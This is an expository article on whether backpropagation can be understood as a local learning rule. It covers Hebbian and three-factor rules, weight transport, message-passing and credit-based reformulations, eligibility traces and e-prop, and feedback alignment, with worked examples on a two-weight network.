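# Backpropagation as a local learning rule, and why locality matters

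## What backpropagation computes, and what makes a learning rule local

Backpropagation is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It computes how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would alter its error on an example, covering all of them in a single sweep from the output back to the input. A training program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over many examples.

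In that sweep, the change to a connection deep inside the network depends on an error at the output, perhaps dozens of layers away, and on the strengths of the connections in between. An ordinary computer can handle this easily because the program can read any part of the network from memory. In a brain, each connection can respond only to what is physically present at that spot. Could a system under that restriction still carry out backpropagation, or something close enough to it to learn as well?

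Neuroscientists care about local rules because they want to know how the brain tunes many layers of neurons at once. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, argue that backpropagation remains a serious candidate because it appears to be the most efficient way to train networks of many areas, and because experimenters have found neurons that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, other primates, mice and birds. Hardware designers care because local rules would suit low-power chips whose circuits imitate neurons. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) mentions both motives, along with the hope that the search for local rules will inspire new machine-learning methods. A third group wants to explain why deep learning works. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward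 Disconnect*, survey decades of network designs and find that the designs have multiplied, but the largest systems are still trained by backpropagation or close relatives of it. If a local rule could do the same job, backpropagation's exact calculation would not explain deep learning's success.

### Units, weights and loss

A neural network consists of units, simple computing elements that loosely imitate neurons. Each unit holds a number called its activity. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data (for example, the brightness of each pixel in a picture), the output layer holds the network's answer, and any layers between them are called "hidden". Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, a number that represents the connection's strength.

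To find a unit's activity, multiply each activity coming in by the weight of its connection, add up the products, and pass the sum through a fixed function f, the activation function. For a unit j that receives connections from units i:

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ  and  aⱼ = f(zⱼ)

Here z is the unit's input and a is its activity. In practice f is nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

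Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. Gradient descent multiplies each entry by a small step size and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight, so every weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss.

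The gradient is hardest to find for weights far from the output. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault may lie in connections in speech areas, in visual areas, or in several places at once, and a parent's correction doesn't show which. The problem of credit assignment is to work out how much each connection contributed to an error or a success.

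### The backpropagation equations

Backpropagation solves the problem by giving every unit an error signal, written δ (delta): how the loss would change if that unit's input z rose slightly. At the output, with half the squared difference as the loss and t as the desired value, this is

δ = f′(z) (a − t)

where f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current input. Many papers in neuroscience, Whittington and Bogacz's among them, use the opposite sign, so that a positive error means "the activity should go up".

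A hidden unit has no desired value of its own. It affects the loss only through the units it feeds, and it affects each of those in proportion to the weight between them. Its error signal is therefore a weighted sum of theirs, multiplied by its own slope:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

The sum runs over the units k in the next layer. Once their error signals are known, this equation gives the error signals of the layer before, and we can repeat it layer by layer back to the first hidden layer. It uses the forward weights, applied in the reverse direction.

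The gradient for any weight is then the error signal of the unit at the receiving end times the activity of the unit at the sending end, and the weight changes by

Δwⱼᵢ = −η δⱼ aᵢ

with η the step size. The saving over brute force is very large. One could find the same gradient by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, at the price of one run for every weight. Backpropagation needs one pass forward and one pass back.

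### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, with the identity as its activation function, so every slope is 1. Let the input be 1, the first weight 0.5 and the second weight 2. The hidden activity is then 0.5 and the output is 1. If the desired output is 2, the error is 1 and the loss, which is half the squared error, is 0.5.

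The error signal at the output is 1 − 2 = −1, so the loss would fall if the output's input rose. The error signal at the hidden unit is the second weight times the output's error signal, 2 × −1 = −2. The gradient for each weight is the error signal at the unit it feeds into, multiplied by the activity that enters the connection.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.5 | 2 |
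| Activity entering the connection | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error signal at the receiving unit | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient | −2 | −0.5 |
| Value after a step of size 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.05 |

With the new weights, the output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. The first gradient can be checked directly. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51, with the other weight at its original value, lowers the loss by about 0.02, twice the change in the weight.

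Most of the improvement comes from the first weight, which is farther from the output. Changing only the second weight would leave the loss at about 0.48, while changing only the first would lower it to 0.18. The proportions depend on the numbers chosen, but larger networks can also depend on their early weights in this way. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) trained a linear network with one hidden layer to fit a function. The loss hardly changed when they adjusted only the output weights, but it fell rapidly towards zero with backpropagation.

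### Hebb's rule and the third factor

The best-known rule for changing a connection without any view of the whole comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it more effective at doing so. The book contains no equations. Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, write the simplest version as a product of the two activities:

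Δwⱼᵢ ∝ aⱼ aᵢ

Everything in this product is present at the connection, so nobody disputes that Hebb's rule is local. But the rule uses no information about the error. In the chain, both products equal 0.5, so a step of size 0.1 raises the weights to 0.55 and 2.05 and the output to about 1.13. This lowers the loss if the desired output is 2, but the rule would make the same change if the desired output were 0, and the loss would then rise from 0.5 to about 0.64.

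A rule that uses only the quantities at the first weight's connection cannot train that weight correctly. Those quantities are the input (1), the hidden activity (0.5) and the weight itself (0.5), and they are the same whether the desired output is 2 or 0, so the rule cannot raise the weight in one case and lower it in the other. Baldi and Sadowski prove more generally that if every layer uses a rule confined to the activities and weights around it, a deep network may learn interesting representations of its inputs but cannot learn complex input-output functions, even when the top layer has access to the targets. *Learning in the Machine* (2016) explains that the learning rule for the deep weights must include the information needed to reach a minimum of the loss, and in such networks nothing carries that information to them. Baldi and Sadowski call the missing route the learning channel.

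A learning rule therefore also needs a signal from outside the two units that a connection joins. A three-factor rule multiplies the activities of the two units by this third signal. In the version that Lillicrap and colleagues use for their nonlinear networks, the change to a connection is the product of the incoming activity, a simple function of the receiving unit's activity, and a "modulator" signal that reaches the receiving unit by another route.

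Backpropagation also fits this form. Its change to a hidden weight is the incoming activity, times the receiving unit's slope, times the weighted sum of later errors. It differs from other three-factor rules in the content of the third factor. That factor can be a single value broadcast to every neuron, as some early theories proposed for the brain's neuromodulators (chemicals that act on many neurons at once). In backpropagation, it is a vectorized signal, which means it can differ from neuron to neuron. Lillicrap and colleagues note that rules built on one broadcast error learn much more slowly as networks grow, because each neuron's contribution becomes harder to pick out from the noise.

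### Local in what sense?

The word "local" covers several requirements, and a method can meet one while failing another.

The most common kind of locality is locality in space, which means that a connection may use only what is present at the connection or at the two units it joins. Whether a rule meets this condition depends on what counts as present. Baldi and Sadowski point out that backpropagation is local if the backpropagated error counts as a local variable of the receiving unit, and otherwise isn't. The final step, multiplying the error signal by the incoming activity, is as local as Hebb's rule, so the dispute is over how the error signal reaches the unit. *Derivation of Hebb's rule* uses a stricter definition, which allows only the activities, input potentials and firing thresholds of the two neurons, because the brain has no way to make a synapse (a connection between neurons)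 change according to neurons it doesn't touch. Some non-locality is harmless, however. In one learning rule discussed in the same work, replacing the only non-local factor with a constant makes the rule local and leaves the final weights unchanged.

Spatial locality is also separate from supervision, though people often confuse the two. A rule that uses a desired output is local if that output is available at the unit, and a rule that uses no desired output is still non-local if it depends on weights elsewhere in the network.

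Under a learning rule that is local in time, a connection cannot rely on stored past activity. Backpropagation breaks this requirement in the chain, where the gradient for the second weight is −1 × 0.5, and the 0.5 is the hidden activity from the forward pass. If a new input of 3 comes through before the error arrives, the hidden activity becomes 1.5 and the product becomes −1.5, which is three times too large. One compromise is an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent activity that is kept at the connection and that later feedback can act on. The problem is much worse in networks that process sequences, because the usual training method runs the calculation backwards through every time step. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, find it hard to see how cortex could do this, since each neuron would have to remember its activity at many separate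 moments. They suspect the brain uses approximations such as eligibility traces instead. Theorists often leave time out of their analysis. *Learning in the Machine*, for example, requires learning rules to be local in both space and time but, for simplicity, analyses only locality in space.

A further requirement is that a rule be local in phase, meaning that it runs the same way all the time, with no outside switch. Some methods are local in space but not in phase. They change each connection using only the activities of the two units it joins, but joint activity weakens the connection while the network is predicting and strengthens it once the correct answer is present. Every connection therefore needs a signal to mark the current phase. Whittington and Bogacz consider it unclear whether the brain has such a signal, though they acknowledge that brain rhythms might provide one. By Max and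 colleagues' count, few proposals are local in phase, and they present their own circuit as one of them.

Engineers often define locality more loosely, by layer or by block. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of training methods for networks that communicate in spikes, counts a scheme as local if its updates use information at the level of the synapse, the neuron or the layer. It treats locality as a constraint on algorithms and doesn't claim strict biological realism. When locality is defined by block, a method could run ordinary backpropagation inside a block of three layers, pass no errors between blocks, and still count as local. That may be enough for a hardware designer, but it doesn't show that a synapse could learn this way, because inside each block the errors still travel through exact copies of the forward weights.

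### The objections from biology

Two critics shaped the debate in the late 1980s. One of them, Stephen Grossberg, described in detail in 1987 what he named the weight transport problem. In the chain, the hidden unit's error signal is −2 because the calculation multiplies the output's error by the second weight. That weight is on the connection from the hidden unit to the output, so the backward route needs an exact copy of it. After one step of learning the weight is 2.05, and the copy has to change to match. Grossberg (2020) restates the objection with a circuit diagram in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*. The forward weights have to appear on the pathways that carry the errors down, but the circuit has no mechanism for moving them there.

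Crick (1989) brought the objection to the readers of *Nature* in *The recent excitement about neural networks*, judging most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". Backpropagation at face value seems to require information to travel rapidly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output (Lillicrap and colleagues, 2016). Axons do carry material in that direction, but orders of magnitude more slowly than they carry activity. A second set of connections, running from later layers to earlier ones, could carry errors fast enough. Neurons in cortex do connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but Whittington and Bogacz observe that the return connection is not always there, and that where it is, its strength would still have to come to match that of the forward connection. The problem also arises in learning chips. *Spike-based alignment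 learning solves the weight transport problem* notes that copying the weights in simulation can show that an algorithm assigns credit successfully, but does not give a chip a way to copy them.

*Towards Biologically Plausible Deep Learning* (Bengio, Lee and colleagues, 2015) expanded the list to six difficulties, including weight transport. Two of the others are now much weaker objections. One is that real neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, while artificial units send smooth values. Lillicrap and colleagues replied in 2020 that a train of spikes can serve as a noisy reading of an underlying rate, and that gradient descent tolerates a lot of noise if the noise is unbiased. The other is that the brain isn't given a desired output. The same group answered that the input can supply one, because a network can learn by predicting one part of what it senses from the rest, or the next moment from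 the previous one.

The remaining difficulties bear directly on locality. One concerns the error signals, which can be positive or negative, while a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. In backpropagation, these signals also change the weights without directly affecting what any unit is currently computing. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists this separation among the ways backpropagation departs from brain-like learning. Conventional networks do not represent the errors in their units at all. A separate program computes them, which Whittington and Bogacz describe as historically a major criticism.

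Bengio and colleagues add that a feedback pathway would need the slope of each forward neuron at its exact operating point, which a neighbouring cell could not easily estimate because neurons are not all alike. The chain example makes the method look easier to implement than it is, partly because every slope in the chain is 1 and this problem does not arise.

The backward pass uses the results of the forward pass, so a brain that ran backpropagation literally would also need a precise clock to alternate between the two. No layer could change its weights until the layers after it had computed their errors, a constraint engineers call update locking. Each unit would have to store its activity and slope from the forward pass until the error came back, and the units nearest the input would have to store theirs the longest.

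## Backpropagation written as messages between neighbouring units

Biological objections to backpropagation are more about how error signals would travel than about the arithmetic. A hidden unit's error signal depends only on the slope of its activation function, the weights on its outgoing connections, and the error signals of the units those connections reach. One can therefore describe backpropagation as a set of units that exchange numbers only with their neighbours.

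### The procedure one unit runs

Suppose every connection can carry a number in each direction. For each training example, unit j does the following:

1. It receives an activity aᵢ along each incoming connection, multiplies it by that connection's weight, and adds up the products to get zⱼ.
2. It computes aⱼ = f(zⱼ) and sends this number to every unit it feeds. It keeps a record of the incoming activities and of its slope, f′(zⱼ).
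3. It waits until each unit k that it feeds has sent back the product wₖⱼδₖ. It adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the stored slope, which gives δⱼ.
4. It sends wⱼᵢδⱼ back along each incoming connection.
5. It changes each incoming weight by −ηδⱼaᵢ.

An output unit skips the wait, because it can work out its error signal from the desired output.

This procedure gives the exact gradient because its third step is the backpropagation equation for a hidden unit. The output units start with correct error signals, and any unit that receives correct messages sends correct messages back, so the error signals are correct in every earlier layer. No unit uses information about the structure of the whole network.

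In the two-weight chain, the output unit sends back −2 and the first weight rises to 0.7, as before. The order of the last two steps matters slightly. If the output unit changed its weight to 2.05 before sending its message, the message would be −2.05 and the first weight would end at 0.705.

The biological objections still apply to this procedure because each unit needs a second channel for signed numbers, return connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and a memory that lasts from the second step to the fifth. The strongest defensible claim is therefore that backpropagation is local if connections work in both directions at the same strength and units have a short-term memory.

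### Why hidden layers need news of the desired output

Baldi's book chapter *The Local Learning Principle* rejects even the conditional claim that backpropagation is local. It holds that a synapse in a physical system can learn only from quantities available at that synapse, in both space and time. The chapter takes these to be the activities of the two neurons and the weight between them, plus the desired output in the last layer. By that definition backpropagation isn't local, a question the earlier paper by Baldi and Sadowski had left open.

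The chapter also suggests that people overlook the problem because most neural networks are computer simulations, in which distance doesn't matter. Baldi and Sadowski imagine a real synapse scaled up a million times, to the size of a fist. At that scale, the tennis racket it helps to control would be 1,000 miles away.

The proof that purely local rules cannot in general minimise the loss starts from the gradient for a hidden-layer weight. This gradient is the receiving unit's error signal times the sending unit's activity, averaged over the training examples. The activity depends on the inputs, but the error signal also depends on the desired outputs. The gradient must be zero at a minimum of the loss, so the position of the minimum depends on the desired outputs too. Under a rule like Hebb's, the hidden weights depend on the inputs alone, so they do not adjust when a change in the desired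 outputs moves the minimum.

Small experiments can make it seem that hidden layers don't need desired outputs to learn usefully. Baldi and Sadowski trained networks of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1, to reproduce logical functions of three inputs. A single trained layer learned 104 of the 256 possible functions. Adding a hidden layer that learned without any desired outputs let the network learn all 256, with any of three local rules in the hidden layer. They say this result raises false hope, and report that such schemes failed on harder data such as handwritten digits, though they don't show those results.

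The proof holds "in most cases", a phrase that, according to the paper, keeps it short of full mathematical rigour. The phrase is meant to exclude trivial cases such as the chain. With a single training example, the chain's second weight can bring the loss to zero by rising to 4, whatever happens to the first. The proof also doesn't fully support the claim that such networks "cannot learn complex functions". It shows that their hidden weights generally won't reach a minimum of the loss, but not how much higher the loss will be. An output layer trained on useful features might still do well.

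The argument still shows that a network generally needs a learning channel to reach a minimum. Baldi and Sadowski consider two physical forms for this channel. Information could travel back along the forward connections, perhaps as slow chemical signals where the forward signals are electrical. They know of no direct evidence for this in the brain but don't rule it out. The information could instead travel along separate connections, but then the return weights must be set somehow.

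They also prove that sending a unit information about the desired output is equivalent to giving it a target value. In the chain, the hidden activity is 0.5 and its error signal is −2, so the equivalent target is 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5. A rule that changes the weight in proportion to the gap between the target and the activity again raises the weight by 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.2.

### Does backpropagation make the best use of the channel?

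Baldi and Sadowski argue that there is probably no better use of the channel. They score each method by its rate, which is the number of bits about the gradient it delivers to each weight, divided by the number of operations this takes per weight. A second score measures gradient alignment, which is 1 when the weights move exactly along the gradient. In the table, W is the number of weights, N the number of units, and D the number of bits the machine uses to store one number.

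| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Rate | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge all weights at once; learn only whether the loss fell | 1/W | 1 | 1/W | of order 1/√W |
| Nudge all weights at once, K times; measure each change in loss | KD/W | K | D/W | of order √(K/W) |
| Nudge each weight in turn; measure the change in loss | D | W | D/W | 1 |
| Nudge each unit's activity in turn; measure the change in loss | D | N | D/N | 1 |
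| Backpropagation | D | 1 | D | 1 |

For a network with a million weights, a thousand units and 32-bit numbers, backpropagation delivers 32 bits of gradient per operation. Nudging the units one at a time delivers 0.032, and nudging the weights one at a time delivers 0.000032. With D-bit numbers, the gradient contains only D bits per weight, and delivering them takes at least one operation per weight, so no method can exceed D bits per operation.

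The theorem does establish a limit, but "optimal" is a strong word for what it proves. It compares backpropagation only with methods that work by perturbation, leaving out those that use separate feedback connections or let the network settle into a new state before learning. The scores also ignore constant factors, so a local method that found the exact gradient in ten passes would score the same as backpropagation.

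Baldi and Sadowski count operations as a digital computer would perform them. They assume that all elementary operations take the same effort and that sending a number backward takes as much as sending it forward, though they acknowledge that other hardware might call for different assumptions. Their count leaves out the work of building return connections and keeping them equal to the forward ones, which is the main difficulty for a brain but requires no extra work in a simulation.

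The alignment score describes a single small step. The direction in which the loss falls fastest at that step may not be the best one over a whole training run, and the score does not measure how well the network will handle new data. The theorem gives engineers a good reason to keep using backpropagation, since no other way of getting the gradient on their machines can take much less computation. It is little help in deciding which method would suit a physical system that has to grow and maintain its own wiring.

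### Surprise, credit and prices

Several authors have redescribed backpropagation in ways that make it look more local. Each redescription needs a source for the error signal, and a reader can examine that source to check whether it removes a non-local requirement or only renames it.

Behrouz and colleagues, in *Nested Learning* (2025), treat each layer's update as the solution to a small problem of its own. Let x be the layer's input, W_old its present weights, and δ the list of its units' error signals, which they call a "local surprise signal". The new weights W are the ones that minimise

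⟨Wx, δ⟩ + ‖W − W_old‖² / (2η)

The first term multiplies each unit's input under the new weights by that unit's error signal and adds up the results. It falls as the units' inputs change in the direction opposite to their error signals. The second term penalises large changes to the weights. For the first weight in the chain, the expression is −2w + 5(w − 0.5)², which is smallest at w = 0.7, the value that backpropagation gives. On this view, a layer is a memory that links each input to the error that followed it.

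Once δ is available, the formula's weight update is local, since the layer needs only its own input and weights. But *Nested Learning* computes δ in the usual way, from the next layer's error signals and the transpose of that layer's weights, so it still requires weight transport. The paper warns against treating δ as given in advance, because the network generates it with the same weights that it is training. The paper aims to design better training algorithms and doesn't offer the formula as a model of the brain.

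Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Contribute to balance, wire in accordance*, go further and propose a physical mechanism. Each neuron in their model has a firing rate and a second internal quantity called credit. A neuron k that receives input from neuron j sends back an amount of credit equal to

cₖ b(zₖ) wₖⱼ

Here cₖ is neuron k's own credit, and b is a "balance function" that peaks when the neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs balance. Neuron j's credit is the total it receives from the neurons it feeds. The weight from neuron i to neuron j changes in proportion to cⱼ b(zⱼ) aᵢ.

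If b equals the slope of the activation function, cⱼ b(zⱼ) is the negative of backpropagation's error signal. In the chain, the output unit has a credit of 1 and the hidden unit a credit of 2, so the weights rise by 0.05 and 0.2, exactly as under backpropagation. Fan and Mysore prove that this holds in any layered network, provided something holds the input activities steady and sets each output neuron's credit to the right value, which for a squared loss is the desired output minus the actual one.

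One proposal is that the receiving cell sends credit back across the synapse by releasing chemical messengers, a process called retrograde signalling. The same synapse then carries activity forward and credit backward, so there is no second weight to keep equal to the first. The model also needs no outside switch between phases. In it, firing settles within milliseconds, credit settles within seconds, and weights change over seconds to minutes. Learning happens only while the input and the output signal are both present.

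This removes weight transport, but only under conditions that only experiments can check. The amount of messenger released must be proportional to the strength of the synapse. Credit must then travel from the ends of the neuron's outgoing fibre to its incoming synapses, which can be far away. Representing negative credit also requires a baseline or a second messenger, because a chemical concentration cannot fall below zero. The input must stay on until the credit has settled, which takes seconds or longer, or the neuron would have to remember its activity. That would suit a static picture much better than speech.

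Fan and Mysore simulated the model with random noise in place of the input and output signals and looked at the patterns of connections that emerged. They didn't train it on any task because, they reasoned, the abilities of backpropagation are already well established. This is fair as long as the equivalence is exact, but it leaves open how well the rule learns when its conditions hold only roughly.

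John Wentworth's *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* draws a third comparison, from economics. In its example supply chain, one company makes ethylene from natural gas, another makes polyethylene from the ethylene, and a third moulds the polyethylene into food containers. The container company buys more polyethylene as long as an extra unit earns more than it costs. At equilibrium, therefore, the price of polyethylene equals the price of containers times the number of extra containers that one more unit yields. The price of ethylene follows from the price of polyethylene in the same way, and the price of gas follows from the price of ethylene. Each price is the price of the next product in the chain times a slope, which is the same calculation as in the backward pass.

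In the chain, suppose an extra unit of output would reduce the loss at a rate of 1, and call this rate its price. Each unit of hidden activity yields two units of output, so its price is 2. A later essay, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, proves that if the firms in such a chain each adjust their own technology to raise their profit at the posted prices, they make the same adjustments as gradient descent.

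The comparison makes it easy to see how units with no information about the rest of a network could still improve the whole, since a firm needs to know only its own technology and the prices it faces. But it assumes the two-way channel without explaining it, because in a market goods already go one way and money the other. The prices also match the gradient only at equilibrium. Wentworth describes a market away from equilibrium as following "an unusual variant of gradient descent". For a brain, the market account renames the error signal and leaves open what would physically serve as the price. An earlier paper, *Cortical prediction markets* (2014), tried to apply the idea to neuroscience. It models neurons as agents that maximise a score and "backpropagate incentives" to one another, so that each becomes more useful to the rest of cortex.

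### Learning from the past without replaying it

Passing messages between neighbours makes backpropagation local in space at best. The network must still store past activity, and it must store more in recurrent networks, where units are connected in loops that carry information from one moment to the next.

The standard way to train recurrent networks is backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as another layer with the same weights. The forward pass runs from the first step to the last. The backward pass then runs in reverse, combining the error signals from the following step with the activities of the current one. The method therefore has to store the activities from every step, and no weight can change until the sequence, or a chosen stretch of it, is over. Baldi and Sadowski extend their channel argument to this case, arguing that information about a desired output at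 one moment has to reach every weight that could have influenced that output earlier.

The chain can show how a system might avoid the storage if the hidden unit keeps half its activity from each step to the next. The input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, and the error depends only on the output at the third step. The hidden activity is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the three steps, and the final output is 0.25. If the desired output is 1.25, the output's error signal is −1. Backpropagation through time gives the hidden unit an error signal of −2 at the third step, −1 at the second and −0.5 at the first. The input was active only at the first step, so the gradient for the first weight is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5.

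The connection could get the same answer without revisiting earlier steps by keeping a running number called an eligibility trace. At every step, the connection halves the trace and then adds the new input, giving 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The trace measures how much the current hidden activity would change if the weight had been slightly larger all along. When the error arrives at the third step, the connection multiplies the trace by the hidden unit's current error signal, giving 0.25 × −2 = −0.5.

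The gradient splits in this way for any recurrent network of this kind:

dL/dwⱼᵢ = Σₜ [dL/dsⱼ(t)] × eⱼᵢ(t)

Here L is the loss, sⱼ(t) is the output of unit j at time t, and eⱼᵢ(t) is the eligibility trace, which measures how that output depends on the weight. The factor in square brackets is the learning signal, which measures how the loss depends on the output. The split into these two factors is exact. The connection can update its trace as time goes on, using the activity it receives and the state of the unit it feeds.

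The learning signal is the difficult part, because a unit's output now may affect other units, which affect others in turn, and some of those effects lie in the future. Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, which Bellec and colleagues introduced for spiking networks in 2020, keeps only each unit's direct effect on the network's output and discards every effect that passes through other units. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) notes that each neuron gets feedback about its own effect on the outcome, but that the rule neglects the paths by which a weight influences the loss through other neurons.

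In the modified chain, e-prop computes the exact gradient because the hidden unit feeds the output directly. In a network with two hidden layers, units in the first hidden layer have no direct connection to the output, so their exact direct effect is zero and they would receive no learning signal. Real-time recurrent learning is exact and also runs forward in time, but it requires tracking each connection's influence on every unit in the network. For 100 fully connected units, that means about a million continuously updated values, compared with about 10,000 for e-prop.

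### When the missing paths matter

*Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (Diaz and Hesse, 2026) describes a case in which whether a network learns at all depends on the discarded effects. In these networks, a burst of spikes temporarily changes the strength of a neuron's outgoing synapses, which can hold a memory for about a second even if the neuron falls silent. To store something useful there, the network has to adjust the neuron's incoming weights, because they determine when it spikes. The credit for those weights runs through the outgoing synapses and the neurons beyond them, a route that e-prop leaves out.

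The main test was delayed association. The network received one of two cues for 50 milliseconds and then, after an 800-millisecond delay, a burst of input that was the same for both cues. It had to output +1 after one cue and −1 after the other. In some runs, both cues had identical starting weights, so no neuron initially responded more strongly to either one and the network had to learn to store the difference. In the others, the starting weights were random, and some neurons happened to respond more strongly to one cue. The table gives test accuracy for networks of 100 neurons, where guessing would score 0.50.

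| Training rule | No initial preference | Preference by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Extended e-prop | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Plain e-prop | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Plain e-prop could learn to use an existing difference but not to create one. The extended rule gives each connection a second eligibility trace, which tracks how the state of the receiving neuron's outgoing synapses depends on that connection's weight. Two controls support the explanation. Backpropagation through time also fell to chance when Diaz and Hesse removed the route through the synaptic state. When they gave e-prop the extra feedback without the second trace, it scored 0.51.

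The second trace also needs a learning signal. Computing it exactly requires weight transport again, because the signal depends on the weights from the neuron to all its targets and from those targets to the output. Diaz and Hesse replaced the signal's weight with a fixed size and a sign taken from a random feedback weight, and accuracy did not fall. The signs were right 53% of the time at first, with larger weights counting for more. After 300 training updates they were right at least 92% of the time, because learning had brought the forward weights into line with the random ones. The fixed size had to be roughly right, since a value four times larger cut accuracy to 0.84.

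These results also bear on ranking methods by how much they reveal about the gradient. On a harder task, where the network had to report whether two cues came from the same group, one of the approximations behind the extended rule lowered the cosine between its memory term and the matching part of the true gradient from 0.67–1.00 to 0.24–0.71. The fully local rule still reached an accuracy of 0.96, against 0.99 for backpropagation through time and 0.56 for plain e-prop. With synapses that weaken after use instead of strengthening, its accuracy was 0.95, against 0.89 for backpropagation through time.

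The networks were small, with 20 to 200 neurons, and each task had a fixed delay and a single yes-or-no answer. Plain e-prop can also learn across delays in some cases. When Diaz and Hesse used ordinary synapses and made half the neurons temporarily harder to fire after each spike, plain e-prop reached 0.98 or more on delayed association in networks of 100 and 200 neurons. The memory in this case is held in the neuron's own state, which the first trace already covers.

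Diaz and Hesse call the extended rule fully local because it needs only traces computed from the neuron's own variables, one random feedback weight per neuron and a broadcast error. It would not meet the stricter definition in *The Local Learning Principle*. The second trace depends on the state of the neuron's outgoing synapses, at the far end of its axon, but the weights that have to change are at its incoming synapses. Diaz and Hesse identify this as a key challenge for any biological version. Fast signals from the axon to the cell body do exist, but nobody knows whether they could carry the necessary information.

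## Sending errors back through separate connections

Diaz and Hesse could replace part of a neuron's learning signal with a random number because learning then aligned the forward weights with that number. Lillicrap and colleagues described this effect in ordinary layered networks in 2016 and named it feedback alignment. Their method sends errors back through separate connections that need not match the forward ones.

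### Fixed random return weights

Feedback alignment changes one symbol in the backpropagation equations. A hidden unit's error signal becomes

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ bⱼₖ δₖ

where bⱼₖ is the strength of the return connection from unit k to unit j. These feedback weights start as random numbers and never change. The output layer learns exactly as it does under backpropagation, since its error signals don't pass through any return connection.

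In the chain, backpropagation multiplies the output's error signal of −1 by the forward weight of 2, which gives the hidden unit an error signal of −2. If the return connection has a weight of 0.3 instead, the hidden unit's error signal is −0.3, which is much too small but has the right sign. A step of size 0.1 then changes the weights to 0.53 and 2.05 and raises the output to about 1.09. Backpropagation raised it to 1.435 with the same step size, but feedback alignment also brings the output to 2 after more steps.

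With a return weight of −0.3, the hidden unit's error signal is +0.3, and the first weight falls when it should rise. After one step, the output drops to about 0.96. If training continues with small steps, however, the weights end at −1.5 and about −1.33, and the output is 2.

To see why, write w₁ and w₂ for the two weights, b for the return weight, and e for the desired output minus the actual one. The input is 1, so the hidden activity equals w₁, and each step makes the changes

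Δw₁ = ηbe  and  Δw₂ = ηew₁

The second change is always w₁/b times the first. If the steps are small, adding them up gives a curve that the weights must follow, however the error varies along the way:

w₂ = 2 + (w₁² − 0.25) / (2b)

With b = −0.3, the first weight falls as long as the output is below 2. The second weight rises at first, to about 2.42, then falls once the hidden activity is negative. The output falls as low as −1.12, and the loss rises from 0.5 to nearly 4.9. But w₁² keeps growing, and because b is negative, this lowers the second weight, which crosses zero when the first weight reaches about −1.2. The second weight then has the same sign as the return weight, so the hidden unit's error signal has the right sign. The output rises to 2, where the curve gives w₂ = 2 − 2/0.6, or about −1.33.

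In a larger network the return signal is a list of numbers, so it can be partly right. Lillicrap and colleagues show that it helps if, on average, it lies within 90° of the signal backpropagation would send. A random signal starts at about 90°, where it neither helps nor harms. The weights into the hidden layer then change according to the return weights, and so come to carry information about them. These changes alter the hidden activities, which shape the changes to the output weights. To show this, the team trained the two sets of weights in turns, and found that errors sent through the random connections became useful to the hidden layer only after the output weights had been trained.

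The angle shrinks during training but never reaches zero, though this partial alignment is enough for easy tasks. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Feedback alignment's error rate was 2.4% after the team randomly deleted half the connections in each direction, which left only a quarter of the pairs connected both ways. This result weakens the objection that cortex sometimes lacks return connections. Another network, with three hidden layers of 1,500 randomly firing units, ran its forward and return pathways simultaneously and without pauses, and had an error rate of 1.8%.

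### Sending the output error straight to every layer

Feedback alignment still passes errors back one layer at a time. Arild Nøkland removed that requirement in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Every hidden layer l receives the output's error signals through a random matrix of its own:

δₗ = f′(zₗ) × (Bₗ δ_output)

Once the output error is known, all the hidden layers can change their weights at the same time. They still have to wait for the forward pass to finish, so this removes only part of update locking. With a single hidden layer the two methods are the same, and the chain behaves as before. Nøkland proved that a large class of return pathways can produce weight changes that reduce the error, but noted that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

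Early reports on larger networks disagreed. According to Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Launay and colleagues found in 2019 that convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights all over an image, did no better than chance at sorting photographs into 100 categories. In 2020, according to Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Launay's group used direct feedback to train transformers (the networks behind today's language models) and graph networks, with performance approaching that of backpropagation.

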